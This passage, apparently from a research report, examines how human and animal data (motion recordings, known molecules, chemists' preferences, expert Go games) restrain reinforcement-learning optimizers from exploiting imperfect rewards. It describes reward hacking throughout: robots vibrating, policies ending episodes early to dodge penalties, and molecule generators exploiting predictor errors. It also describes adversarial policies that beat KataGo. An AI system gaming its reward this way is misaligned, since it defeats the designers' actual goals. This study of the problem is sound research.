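The experiment used 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, which simulated about 4.2 years of practice. Escontrela and colleagues then measured the robot's speed and cost of transport under each policy. Cost of transport is the mechanical power of the motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. All these figures come from simulation.

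| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, task reward only | Speed, 13 style terms | Speed, motion prior | Cost, task reward only | Cost, 13 style terms | Cost, motion prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The vibrating robot follows the commanded speed most closely of the three, missing it by about 0.02 m/s on average, while the other two miss by about 0.06. The robot with the motion prior is always a little slow, and the one with the 13 terms is a little fast. But the vibrating robot uses 5 to 13 times as much energy as the one with the prior.

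With a motion prior based on 4.5 seconds of recorded dog movement, the robot used 21% to 32% less energy than with the hand-written list. But compared with vibrating, the list's 13 terms still saved 92% to 96% as much energy as the prior did. It seems that designers can write a nearly complete list for walking on flat ground, since a body can shake, scrape and bounce in only so many ways. Here the recordings mainly replaced the labour of writing and tuning the list.

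The recordings did add something that none of the listed penalty terms covers. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the real robot switched from a pace to a canter, with all its feet off the ground during part of the stride. It also followed commands at speeds not in the recordings and took sharp turns on a marked route.

The experiment also gives a little evidence about restraint. The training algorithm adjusted its learning rate so that each update moved the policy by only about 0.01 nats. The task-only policy seems likely to have trained under the same setting, and if so, small steps did not prevent the vibration. This is not surprising, because there were more than 30,000 updates and nothing limited the total change.

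### Is natural motion efficient and safe?

Peng and colleagues suggest that natural motion implicitly encodes properties such as safety and energy efficiency, which robots need but designers find hard to specify. Escontrela and colleagues explain their energy figures by saying that evolution made dogs efficient and that the policy extracted some of that efficiency from the recordings. This is the plainest form of the knowledge reading. The low cost of transport fits it, but would also fit a simpler explanation, that any smooth gait uses less energy than one trained with penalty terms that nobody had tuned for energy.

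The discriminator rewards motion that resembles the recordings, whether or not that motion is efficient, so any efficiency has to come from the recordings. Peng and colleagues used the same method to train characters to shamble like zombies and to cartwheel across stepping stones. On a task that required walking to a target, characters trained on zombie recordings scored 0.50 out of 1, and those trained on ordinary walking and running recordings scored 0.63. At dribbling a football, the scores were 0.60 and 0.78.

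An animal's efficiency also has to carry over to a robot with a different body. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025) notes that its authors knew of no clear analysis showing that imitating animals saves energy on robots with fewer joints. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) argue that a motion prior captures the visible gait but misses the passive dynamics, such as the way an animal's legs absorb an impact without effort. They added a reward for how well the robot's body softens impacts passively, which cut the cost of transport by up to 32% in tests that included both motion priors and hand-written rewards. A gain that large suggests that the recordings had not conveyed all of the animal's efficiency.

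A more serious challenge to the knowledge reading is that some of this knowledge is easy to write down. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to move while using little mechanical energy, with no animal data. One well-chosen term, for energy use, reproduced much of what a recording would have shown. On flat ground, the robots developed gaits like those of horses and sheep at different speeds, and on rough ground their steps became irregular, as animals' steps do.

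The weight of an energy term is hard to choose. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* warns that a robot with a heavy energy term may fail to follow commands or not move at all. People who use motion priors still add such terms. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025), a four-legged robot learns natural gaits from a motion prior, but energy remains a separate objective.

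There is less evidence on safety. Recorded motion doesn't clearly beat a good list of penalty terms at preventing falls, which are one kind of danger. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots on about three hours of recorded human walking and running, using a reward for tracking the recordings instead of a discriminator. Their comparison policy used no human data and had about fifteen kinds of hand-written term to shape its posture, joints and feet. In simulation, the two policies withstood pushes about equally well and followed most commands with similar accuracy. The policy with human data moved much more like a person, swinging its arms and stepping from heel to toe, but was slower to reach high speeds. It still needed five hand-written terms for smoothness, torque and the feet.

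### Where the recordings run out

Robots can also learn techniques from the recordings that trial and error might miss. In *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a motion prior for a fallen humanoid robot, which learned from the reference motion to push against the ground with its arms as it got up. Zhang and colleagues' robots handled commands to move very slowly better than the comparison policy did, probably because the recordings included people shuffling.

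The robot may also never learn what the recordings leave out. Peng and colleagues trained a character to move at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, it scored 0.90 out of 1. With only walking, it scored 0.46 and never ran, even though the task reward favored running. With only running, it scored 0.63 because it couldn't go slowly enough. The style reward had the same weight each time, so the content of the recordings made the difference, as the knowledge reading predicts. The drawback is that the character lost a good solution because nobody had recorded it.

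The limit isn't absolute. One of their characters had recordings of people getting up, and when it fell forward it tucked into a roll to get up faster, which none of the recordings showed. But training with the critic can also produce a poor imitation. A character that was supposed to copy a front flip learned to shuffle forwards without falling. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, says that motion priors are generally more likely than direct tracking of a recording to get stuck on a poor solution, especially for fast, difficult movements.

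Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, responded by using a motion prior for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running and jumping. Their robot was a pair of humanoid legs with 12 joints. They argue that running and jumping need larger and more explosive movements than the recordings contain, so a discriminator would penalize the right behaviour. The argument is plausible, and the walking-only result of Peng and colleagues supports it. The figures in Wu and Wang's paper don't test it, because they compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it. For running with the prior, Wu, Wang and colleagues offer only a prediction that the robot would probably settle into a smooth fast walk.

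Even where the prior was on, it was a small part of the reward. For walking, the style reward could add at most 0.06 per step, while the reward for following the commanded velocity had a weight of 5, scaled by 0.8. Most of the shaping came from hand-written terms for posture, height, smoothness, torque, knee collisions and foot height, and every gait also had a hand-designed pattern of joint angles to follow. Goose-stepping had extra terms for straight legs, lifted calves and kicking feet. The jumping reward even included the sort of patch that a motion prior is supposed to make unnecessary, a penalty during the standing phase to stop the robot from collecting reward with small hops.

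*Push the Limit* (2026) suggests that fast gaits aren't the obstacle. It kept a motion prior for a humanoid robot that sprints and takes corners at speed, but the prior contributed only 20% of the reward. It also used a separate discriminator for each skill to prevent mode collapse, in which the policy imitates a few of the recorded motions and ignores the rest. The style reward was kept from going negative because, when negative values were allowed, the policy learned to end its training episodes early to avoid penalties.

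Whether the recordings cover the situation and how strongly the prior influences training probably matter more. Zhang and colleagues varied both by dividing the training between copying the recordings and following arbitrary commands. With commands alone, the torso began to wobble and the arms swung unnaturally. With recordings alone, the robot fell when told to step sideways, which people in the recordings seldom did. An even split avoided both problems. An imitation policy trained before this stage fell most often when it had to move sideways and turn at once, the rarest combination in the data. Human motion became misleading outside the data, as the knowledge reading predicts.

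Difficult terrain raises the same problem, because a robot has to depart from flat-ground walking to cross a gap or a staircase. Han, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRIOR* that adversarial training becomes less stable as the robot departs further from its reference, so they replaced the discriminator with a generator that blends recorded gaits for the robot to follow. Their recordings show how people step but not where the edge of a stair is, so they added hand-written terms for foot placement. The term with the largest weight penalizes tripping over obstacles.

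### A critic that sees forces

A discriminator judges motion only by the quantities it receives. In the original method these are the velocity of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet, but no forces. When Peng and colleagues left out the velocities, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground lay in a fixed pose instead. The pose matched a single frame of a roll quite well, and the remaining inputs weren't enough for the discriminator to distinguish it from rolling.

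*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces these inputs for a humanoid robot that has to recover from pushes. Its adversarial dynamics prior uses the same loss and form of reward, but the discriminator receives the velocity of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the force under each foot and whether each foot touches the ground. It also receives the command and how far the robot is from following it. The discriminator evaluates windows of eight time steps instead of single transitions.

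Lee and colleagues generated the reference data with trajectory optimization, not from people or animals. This method calculates a motion that minimizes a written objective while obeying physical constraints. The objective was the error in velocity plus penalties on angular momentum and contact force. The model was a single rigid body with two feet, subject to Newton's laws and limits on friction, and they also fixed when each foot should touch the ground.

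To isolate the effect of the inputs, they trained an ordinary motion prior on the same calculated trajectories, converted into joint movements. They then gave the simulated robots sudden pushes in four directions, each changing the robot's velocity by 3 m/s.

| What supplies the extra reward | Pushes survived |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task reward | 5.5% |
| Hand-made distance on forces, momentum and contacts | 14.1% |
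| Discriminator on joint movements | 73.4% |
| Discriminator on forces, momentum and contacts | 91.4% |
| The same, without foot forces | 82.0% |
| The same, without angular momentum | 45.3% |
| The same, without foot contacts | 30.5% |
| The same, with one time step instead of eight | 28.1% |

The new discriminator also reduced the average recovery time from 4.76 to 2.48 seconds, probably because a push changes momentum and foot forces almost immediately but joint angles only later. In a separate measurement, the deviation from normal reached half its peak within 20 milliseconds in the new inputs, compared with 160 milliseconds in the joint movements. A discriminator that receives only leg data is unlikely to penalize a robot whose legs are in a natural position while its body is rotating towards a fall.

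Adding more physics to the discriminator doesn't automatically improve it, though. Without momentum or contact information, the new discriminator did worse than the ordinary one. It was also sensitive to the length of the window, with the robot surviving 49.2% of pushes at four steps and 33.6% at sixteen. Somebody had to find the right inputs, and the recordings didn't supply that expert knowledge.

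The hand-made distance in the table used the same reference data and the same quantities as the best discriminator, but rewarded the robot for being near the average of each reference motion. Rewarding closeness to good examples was evidently not enough when the measure of closeness was crude. Lee and colleagues tried only one such measure, so a better one might narrow the gap with the discriminator.

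This case also separates the two parts of the knowledge reading. The reference carried expertise, but it wasn't human behaviour, and engineers had already stated it as equations for a very simple body. Those equations don't directly apply to a robot with 29 joints, so the discriminator turned the expertise into a reward for that robot. Lee and colleagues didn't train a discriminator on recorded human motion, so we don't know how well that would have worked instead.

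## Drug design: models of known molecules and of chemists' judgement

Medicinal chemists take years to learn to judge which molecules are worth pursuing as drugs, and they use that judgement to decide which compounds a laboratory should make and test next. Nobody has equations for what makes a molecule worth pursuing, whereas engineers can write down much of the physics of balance. This makes drug design a good place to look for unstated expertise, since researchers also know who has it and can ask them.

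A molecule generator is a program that proposes new molecules, usually as SMILES strings, which spell out atoms and bonds as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The proxy reward usually comes from a property predictor, a second program trained on lab measurements of known molecules. It might estimate how likely a new molecule is to act on a particular protein.

### High scores for bad molecules

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) used three kinds of generator to search for molecules that scored highly on predictors for three proteins. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their study, the high-scoring molecules often contained reactive pairs of double bonds, nitrogen-fluorine bonds, and long chains of non-carbon atoms that chemists could not feasibly make. A medicinal chemist would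 have rejected such molecules despite their high scores.

The predictor's inputs help to explain this. It received a fingerprint of each molecule, 1,024 yes-or-no entries that record which small fragments the molecule contains. Its score was the share of decision trees that classified the molecule as active. A molecule with the right fragments can score well however oddly they fit together. The training data couldn't correct this because it contained only molecules that laboratories had made and tested. Whether a molecule could exist never came up, just as the thickness of a lens didn't.

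Renz and colleagues also suspected that the generators were exploiting the predictor's errors. For each protein, they trained one control predictor on the same data with a different random seed, and another on a separate half of the data. A truly active molecule should tend to score well on all three predictors. As the generators raised the score they were optimizing, both control scores lagged behind, and the score from the predictor trained on separate data sometimes fell.

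Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, found a simpler explanation for the gap. The predictors already disagreed on molecules held back from training and close variants of them. For the protein EGFR, even the molecules that the main predictor scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control predictor, which was trained on separate data. The data sets were small, one with only 40 active molecules. Selecting high scorers therefore favours molecules that the main predictor overrates by chance, even among molecules similar to those in the data sets.

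When Langevin and colleagues set up tasks on which the predictors agreed, and started the generators from similar molecules, most of the gap disappeared, but the bad chemistry remained. One generator still produced repeated tetrazoles, which are small rings made mostly of nitrogen, and long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms. Better predictors would reduce the errors about activity, but they aren't meant to measure whether a molecule is stable or can be made, so that knowledge has to come from another source.

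### Lists of forbidden fragments

Pharmaceutical companies already keep lists of what chemists dislike. Substructure filters, such as Novartis's NIBR filters, flag any molecule that contains an undesirable group of atoms from a set list. Chemists also use numerical rules, such as limits on a molecule's size, and a drug-likeness score called QED that combines several properties. All of these are enumerated constraints. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), a review, still includes substructure filters and property ranges among the safeguards against reward hacking.

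The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies to drug design because chemistry is rich and "drug-like" is vague. A rule against nitrogen–fluorine bonds, for example, does not exclude a chain of sulphur atoms. In a conference talk, Ryabchenko (2025) presented a pipeline with five stages of filtering, because generators that do well on popular benchmarks often fail to produce medicinally plausible compounds.

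Whether chemists can make a molecule is a more definite question. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, used a program that plans syntheses to measure how often generators propose molecules that nobody can readily make. They found that hand-built scores for synthetic complexity can steer a generator towards makeable molecules, although these scores are also only proxies.

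Guo and Schwaller (2025) put the synthesis planner directly into the reward. Researchers had mostly used planners to filter finished molecules, because running one on every candidate took too much computation, but a generator that needs few candidates makes this practical. A planned route comes much closer to defining success than a list of forbidden fragments does. But it covers only one of the things chemists care about, and the planner can make mistakes.

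### REINVENT and the exponential formula

*Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues, 2017) describes REINVENT, a method meant to avoid handwritten rules. It begins with a neural network that writes SMILES strings one character at a time, trained on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their measured effects. This network is the prior, called the reference policy earlier in this report. Of the strings it generated, 94% represented valid molecules, and 90% of those molecules were new.

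A copy of the network, called the agent, then learns to design molecules. For each molecule A that it generates, a scoring function gives a proxy reward S(A) between −1 and 1. The method then sets a target for the log-probability that the agent should give to A:

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(A)=\log P_{\text{prior}}(A)+\sigma\,S(A).$$

The number σ determines how much the score counts. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the agent's log-probability, over batches of 128 molecules it has just generated.

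This recipe has the same optimum as a KL penalty, although it has no explicit KL term. Exponentiating the target gives the prior probability times exp(σS), which is the exponential formula with penalty weight β = 1/σ, except that it isn't divided by Z.

The training steps match as well. If each update treats its batch as fixed data, and P is the agent's policy, then the average gradient of the squared error is

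$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\log P-\log P_{\text{prior}}-\sigma S)\,\nabla\log P\big]=2\,\nabla\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{prior}})-\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[S]\big).$$

The two sides are equal because ∇log P averages to zero over the agent's own molecules. For the same reason, the target probabilities don't need to sum to one. So each step has the same average effect as a step on the KL-penalized reward.

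One of Olivecrona and colleagues' experiments can be used to check the formula. They rewarded similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, with σ = 15, after removing 1,804 similar molecules from the prior's training data. A near-copy that lacks one methyl group has a similarity of 0.87, which gives it a score of 0.74, while celecoxib itself scores 1. The prior's log-probability was −15.2 for the near-copy and −19.2 for celecoxib. Relative to the near-copy, celecoxib gains 15 × 0.26 = 3.9 nats from its higher score and loses 4.0 from its lower prior probability, so the formula predicts nearly equal shares of the output. After 1,000 training steps, each molecule made up about a third of the output.

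### What the prior contributes

The simplest test was to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid molecule without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string 0, and a molecule with sulphur −1. Olivecrona and colleagues compared their agent with two other networks that started from the same prior. One learned from the score alone, and the other from the score plus the prior's log-probability. The last three columns describe the sulphur-free molecules.

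| Network | Without sulphur | Average molecular weight | Rotatable bonds | Aromatic rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before training | 66% | 371 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Score alone | 98% | 585 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Score plus log-probability | 92% | 232 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| REINVENT agent | 98% | 367 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The network that learned from the score alone soon wrote strings made mostly of the letter C, which stand for long carbon chains. It avoided sulphur exactly as often as the agent did, so this is close to a fair test, which would compare the two at equal proxy reward. The network also began from known molecules and had a learning rate one fifth of the agent's, yet it still reached an absurd optimum, which the agent avoided because it was continually pulled towards the prior.

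Adding the prior's log-probability to the reward prevented the carbon chains but produced small, simplistic molecules. Unlike a KL penalty, this sum has no entropy term to reward variety, so the best policy repeats whichever string has the highest total. Short strings have an advantage because each further character multiplies the probability by a number below one, so the most probable molecules are not typical ones.

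Avoiding sulphur was easy because most of the prior's molecules already contained none, so the agent could do it by moving about 0.3 nats from the prior. A harder test used a predictor of activity on DRD2, a dopamine receptor, and a prior trained without any of the known active molecules. The predictor rated 2% of this prior's molecules and 96% of the agent's as active, a change that requires moving at least 3.6 nats.

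A high predicted activity is weak evidence by itself, but the agent also generated 7% of a held-out set of molecules that experiments had shown to be active. Neither the prior nor the predictor had trained on these molecules. When the prior's training data included the known active molecules, the agent generated 13%. The prior's training data therefore affected which good solutions the agent found, but the agent could still use general patterns of chemistry to reach molecules missing from that data.

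Even with the penalty, errors in the predictor can still badly mislead the agent. At σ = 7, the agent can multiply the odds of generating a top-scoring molecule rather than a bottom-scoring one by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The method is still in use. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) uses it in REINVENT 4, a later version. *Logos* (2026), which trains a language model to reason about molecules before proposing one, uses an explicit KL penalty. It also patches its reward against copying. One term shrinks when words such as "example" appear often in the model's reasoning, and falls to zero if the molecule matches an example in the prompt.

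A prior based on all known molecules can still let the search reach molecules where the predictor is inaccurate, because the predictor has usually trained on far fewer. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the search near the predictors' training data. They designed molecules to block EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, using predictors for activity, metabolic stability and passage through membranes. A design received no reward unless it was similar enough to at least one molecule in each predictor's training data. The similarity thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43.

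Without the thresholds, the predicted properties improved, but the designs were far from any known EGFR inhibitor. With the thresholds, the designs contained quinazoline, a double ring characteristic of known inhibitors, even though Yoshizawa and colleagues had removed the approved EGFR drugs from the training data. The restraint reading could explain this, since the rule keeps only designs where the predictors have data. But chemists chose which molecules to make, so staying near the molecules in those data also passes on the chemists' design habits, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

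A program can also easily generate molecules that resemble known ones without doing anything useful. Renz and colleagues wrote one that inserts a single carbon atom at a random place in a known molecule. On a standard benchmark for how well generators imitate known chemistry, all its molecules counted as valid and new, and their properties matched those of real molecules almost perfectly.

A model trained on known compounds learns which molecules chemists have made, including their failures, but not why they made them. *The Chemical Imitation Game* (2026) argues that an experienced chemist considers whether a laboratory can afford to make a molecule, how the body will break it down and whether the company can patent it. Training data only partly capture this reasoning.

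### Thirty-five chemists and 5,000 choices

Another approach is to learn directly from chemists' judgements. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of molecules to 35 chemists at Novartis and asked which they would take further in an early search for a drug. The researchers kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and by instinct. They collected more than 5,000 choices over several months.

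Choung and colleagues trained a plausibility critic on chemists' comparisons of molecules. It scores each molecule based on its fragments and other computed properties. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a chemist prefers one molecule to the other, as with chess ratings. The critic can rank molecules that no chemist has compared directly, so the researchers didn't need to show the same molecule many times.

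Two trial rounds, one with nine chemists and the other with 14, measured how much the chemists agreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. With two roughly balanced options, this means that two chemists agreed on about 70% of the pairs in the first round and 66% in the second. Chemists agreed with their own earlier choices more than with each other, with average kappas of about 0.6.

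Before the second round, Choung and colleagues removed every compound that the NIBR filters flagged. The drop in agreement is small and the groups of chemists differed in size, so it may mean nothing. But it would make sense if chemists agreed most about faults already on the lists.

The critic's AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, rose from 0.6 with 1,000 choices to more than 0.74 with 5,000. It was still rising when the data ran out. But disagreement among chemists limits how high it can rise. If two chemists agree on 70% of pairs, even a perfect model of the majority's opinion would predict one chemist's choice only 70% to 82% of the time.

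Choung and colleagues compared the critic's scores with many standard computed properties to find out whether it had learned anything new. No correlation exceeded about 0.4, and the closest match was QED. They conclude that the critic captures something the existing measures miss. That is plausible, but a correlation of about 0.4 only means that no single property explains more than about 16% of the variation in the scores. Several properties together could explain much more, and some of the rest is surely noise.

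The compounds that passed the NIBR filters but got bad scores are better evidence. Choung and colleagues show four. A new pattern could catch some of the faults, such as a nitro group on an aromatic ring, but the molecules mostly seemed unattractive for more general reasons, such as being too complex or combining great flexibility with too many features. Choung and colleagues think that rules for such faults are possible in theory but would be hard to write and would probably miss cases. They built the critic and picked the examples themselves, and they call their opinion subjective. Still, the examples suggest that the critic learned something the written rules miss.

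Chemists' shared preferences may also include shared prejudices. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012) modelled the choices of individual chemists and found that one cared most about size, favouring larger fragments, and another about polarity. Training on many chemists averages out such personal habits, but it can't show whether the remaining preferences reflect expertise or fashion. Testing that would require comparing the critic's scores with how the compounds later performed, and its training data contain only preferences.

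### Optimizing against the chemists' score

Choung and colleagues also used the critic to guide a generator pretrained on known molecules. Optimizing for good scores produced molecules with sensible proportions and groups common in real drugs, while optimizing for bad scores produced molecules with long flexible chains, azides and other reactive groups.

The good results depended on stopping the optimization in time. The critic's scores for real molecules range from about -9 to 9, and when the generator pushed scores beyond that range, its molecules became odd and sometimes invalid. Choung and colleagues attribute this to the generator overexploiting the critic on kinds of molecules absent from the critic's training data, which also happens with reward models trained on people's preferences about text. They found it useful to constrain the optimization or stop it near the limit of that range.

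The critic's training helps to explain the failure. In the main study, the chemists saw only compounds that had already passed the NIBR filters and several limits on size and drug-likeness. They never had to reject an obviously absurd molecule, so the critic has to extrapolate when it scores one. Such a critic can supplement the hand-written lists but can't safely replace them. Penalizing the generator for departing from a model of known molecules, as REINVENT does, might also have kept it close to the kinds of molecules the critic was trained on, but the study doesn't report testing this.

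van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, nevertheless argue for reinforcement learning from chemists' feedback. Generators can "cheat" combined scores, they write, by meeting every formal objective without serving the project's purpose, and no formula yet captures what an experienced drug hunter would notice. They also point out that what makes a molecule attractive depends on the project and changes as new data arrive. A critic trained once, on a deliberately vague question about early screening, can't follow those changes, so the chemists would have to keep giving feedback.

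Novartis uses the critic more cautiously, to filter large sets of compounds without a chemist checking each one. According to the 2026 review, errors in a score do relatively limited harm when the score only ranks finished molecules, and are more dangerous when a generator optimizes it. A filter with errors will let some bad molecules through, but no optimizer is searching for them.

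## Go and Diplomacy: where human play limits an agent and where it is needed

Chemists can improve a molecule generator because its reward leaves out some of what makes a good drug. In a board game, the rules decide who wins, so the reward is complete and doesn't need correcting with human examples. Those examples can still help or hurt a program's play. Go programs became stronger when researchers stopped training them on human games. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game, a program that has never seen people play does badly among them because it hasn't learned how they cooperate.

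### Move 37

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and whatever one gains the other loses. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes a Wired report that the commentators couldn't begin to evaluate AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, and that the European champion, Fan Hui, called it "not a human move". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page on the project's history, credits the move with upending centuries of traditional wisdom.

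A penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged move 37. Suppose the reward is the probability of winning, and the alternative is a move that people play half the time. The log-ratio of the two moves' probabilities under human play is 8.5. At a penalty weight of 0.01, move 37 has to raise the chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points more than the alternative does before the exponential formula makes the two equally likely. At a weight of 0.1, the required advantage is 85 points, which hardly any single move could provide in an even position. A quantilizer with q = 1% would play move 37 at most 1 time in 100.

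Lee Sedol won the fourth game with a move that Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. So a person can find a move that has a tiny probability under a human policy. An imitation model predicts what experts usually play, so it tends to give low probability to a great player's best moves, which are unusual almost by definition.

AlphaGo's own search relied on a policy that had learned from human games, and it found move 37 anyway. The reason lies in how the search uses that policy. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations of the game, and in each position it tries the move a with the highest value of

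$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}.$$

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, τ(a) is its probability under the policy, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability under the policy and few tries so far. If π(a) is the share of tries that went to a, the bonus is approximately λτ(a)/π(a), with λ = c/√N.

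The search always tries the move with the highest total, which pushes the totals towards equality. Equal totals are also the condition for the best policy under the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),$$

so tree search approximately solves a KL-penalized problem. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, build on this result from earlier work.

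This penalty differs in two ways from the one used so far. Its weight shrinks as the search goes on, halving each time the number of simulations quadruples. The divergence is also reversed, so it averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the new policy's. This penalizes a policy for abandoning what people do, but very little for adding something they never do. If a policy copies people half the time and otherwise plays a move they never play, the reversed divergence is only 0.7 nats, while the original is infinite.

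The difference is large in the three-action example from the first section. With the human-like reference and a weight of 2, the usual penalty gives the highest-scoring action a probability of 0.75%, and the reversed penalty gives it 77%. Under the reversed penalty, the agent can play a brilliant move if the reward is right, but it can just as easily choose an absurd optimum if the reward is wrong.

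### Go without human games

In 2017 DeepMind removed human games from its Go training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random moves. In each position, tree search improved on the network's move probabilities. Training then adjusted the network to predict the improved probabilities and the winner of the game, which made the next round of search stronger.

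After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The two programs differed in more than their use of human data, so this result alone doesn't show that human games had limited the older one. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also used human data and hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

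Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences during training, then came to favor variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. Training on human games would have taught it ladders from the start, so human data can speed up early training. But a fixed penalty for departing from human play would have kept discouraging the new corner sequences long after the program could evaluate them without human guidance.

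### Strategies that an amateur can refute

Training only by self-play can leave weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

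The first version of the attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. Their next opponent led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This opponent won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

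The reward in Go is exact only at the end of the game. Before that, the program relies on a network's estimate of who will win, which is a proxy for the result. KataGo's estimate is excellent in positions that arise between strong players, but it fails on large rings of stones, which strong players seldom let an opponent surround.

Training KataGo on more examples of the attack didn't fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions of KataGo that had practised on ring positions. One version never lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining the attacker won 92% of games against it with a slight variant of its old strategy. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less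 than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it. Human players see only subtle differences between these attacks and can stop each about as easily as the others.

Changing the type of network didn't help either, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spots as the agent, so it never punishes a mistake they share. The experiments don't test whether training on human games would have prevented this weakness. Records of expert games probably contain few such rings, because experts see the danger and avoid it. Amateurs have an advantage because they understand in general when a group of stones is safe, and an imitation model might not learn that from moves alone.

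### Seven players and their conventions

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All seven players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can attack, defend, or support another player's unit, and since a lone attack rarely succeeds, players need allies even though only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3% each.

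If self-play converges to an equilibrium in a balanced, purely competitive two-player game, the resulting strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With more players there can be many equilibria, and a strategy from one may fail completely among people who play another.

Suppose two allies in Diplomacy want to take a province, which requires one to attack and the other to support. Either can attack as long as they agree, but people choose the northern ally 90% of the time. Two copies of a self-taught agent will succeed every time under either arrangement, so training doesn't favour the northern one. About half of all training runs will settle on the southern ally attacking, and those agents will succeed with people only 10% of the time. The reward is correct, and optimizing it harder won't help, because self-play provides no information about which ally people choose.

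In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on two versions of Diplomacy by self-play, with no human data. For the two-player version, France against Austria, they invited top human players to practise against DORA as often as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and most of its games as France, the harder side. Its average score was 78% after adjusting for luck.

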